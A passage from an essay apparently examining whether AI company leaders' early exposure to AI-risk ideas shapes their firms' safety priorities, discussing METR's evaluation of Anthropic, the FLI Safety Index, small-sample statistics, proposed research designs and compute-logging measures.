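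Outside evaluators see more than the public does, but they can't always share it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. AP (2026) reported its main finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable safety motive, but a company trying to protect its lead could give the same explanation.

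In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute relied on public documents to grade eight companies on their safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five, including Meta and Musk's xAI, got a D or D−. So the companies whose founders had early contact with AI-risk ideas did best. But the institute comes from the same AI-risk communities, and its index rewards things they have long asked for, such as published plans for controlling very powerful AI. A company may score well because its leaders know what AI-risk researchers want to read, even if it gives up no more for safety than its rivals do.

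### Why six companies are too few

Suppose a researcher ranks six AI companies by a trustworthy measure of safety priorities, and three have leaders who were exposed early to AI-risk ideas. The number of different sets of three companies that could take the top three places is:

(6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 20

If exposure makes no difference, all 20 sets are equally likely, so the exposed companies would take the top three places by chance 5% of the time. That ranking is the strongest possible result with six companies, and it only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. If an unexposed company came third and an exposed one fourth, the probability of a result at least that favourable would be 10%.

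A perfect ranking in the opposite direction would be interesting too, since critics say worried founders sped up the AI race. A researcher who would have reported either result has to count both, which raises the probability of a perfect ranking in either direction to 1 in 10 as well.

The companies are also not independent, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. If those two count as one case, there are five cases, two of them exposed, and the chance of a perfect ranking rises to 1 in 10. Using several measures also makes a perfect ranking by luck more likely. With four unrelated measures of safety priorities, the six companies would produce at least one about 19% of the time.

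The Safety Index seems to offer stronger evidence, provided that the researcher classified the leaders before seeing the grades. In that case, three exposed companies would take the top three of eight places by chance only 1 time in 56. If Musk's xAI, which came fourth, also counts as exposed, the probability is 1 in 70. A researcher who had already seen the grades could easily find a reason to include Musk, who heard Hassabis's warning in 2012, or to exclude him if xAI had come last. Apart from their founders' reading, the top three companies are also all prominent Western developers under heavy scrutiny, while three of the eight companies are Chinese.

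### A better test

Researchers should first classify leaders' early exposure to concerns about AI safety without knowing how their companies behaved. They could collect dated records, such as forum posts, conference programmes and donations, from before each person first led an AI company or team. Two people could then score the records with names and employers removed, using rules set in advance for whether one book or one conversation counts as exposure. The researchers would publish the scores before collecting any data on safety priorities.

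This would prevent convenient classification, but people would still have chosen which forums to join. A partial solution is to compare people by the exposure available to them, whether or not they took it up. Student groups for effective altruism opened at different universities in different years, so researchers could compare AI leaders who studied the same subject at the same university just before and just after a group opened. Schoar and Zuo used the year CEOs turned 24 for much the same reason. The weakness is that groups may have opened where interest in AI risk was already growing.

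Testing whether early concern has lasted also requires a common measure of outcomes. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every company log its computing work and publish how much goes to each use. In their example, research into new capabilities takes 66% of a company's computing power without a slowdown and 20% with one. They admit that the basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but think that further checks could limit the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough to verify a change from 66% to 20%, but it would work poorly for comparing two companies that each devote a few percent of their computing power to safety.

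The sample would also have to be much larger. As a rule of thumb, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* standard deviations if each group has about 16 ÷ *d*² members. If exposed leaders raised safety priorities by one standard deviation, which would be a very large effect, 16 companies with exposed leaders and 16 without would be enough. For half a standard deviation, the test would need 64 of each.

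Fewer than 128 companies are building the most powerful AI. Small start-ups could be added to the sample, but many of them build nothing dangerous enough to force a hard choice about safety. Research teams inside the large companies would be a better addition, although teams at the same company follow the same rules and so are not fully independent. If exposure varied only between companies, with ten teams in each and a correlation of 0.3 between teams in the same company, matching 128 independent cases would require about 470 teams at 47 companies.

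Comparing exposed and unexposed team leaders within the same company requires far fewer teams, because the shared rules affect both groups. With the same correlation, about 90 teams would be enough. The comparison applies the logic of firm fixed effects to teams. Researchers would have to exclude dedicated safety teams, since companies choose worried people to run them. The results would describe only team leaders, who may be less able than a chief executive to change what their company does.

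Leadership changes would help distinguish between the explanations. If an exposed leader leaves and the share of computing power used for safety falls within months while the staff stay the same, the leader probably mattered. A slow fall over several years, as new people arrive, would suggest staff selection. If the share changes at several companies in the same quarter, outside pressure is more likely.

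But researchers would need to establish why each leader left. At OpenAI, Leike resigned after his team had struggled to get computing power, so a before-and-after comparison could mistake the cause of his departure for its effect. Departures due to illness or death would be more informative, as in the corporate studies, but they are rare.

Amodei's Race to the Top also makes the effect of early concern harder to measure. If other companies copy Anthropic's practices, early concern could make the whole industry safer and leave no difference between companies for a researcher to find. Dates of adoption might reveal copying. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI announced its own programme with four outside groups, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI may have been imitating Anthropic,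 but a White House accord had called for similar steps across the industry, so it may have been responding to the government instead.
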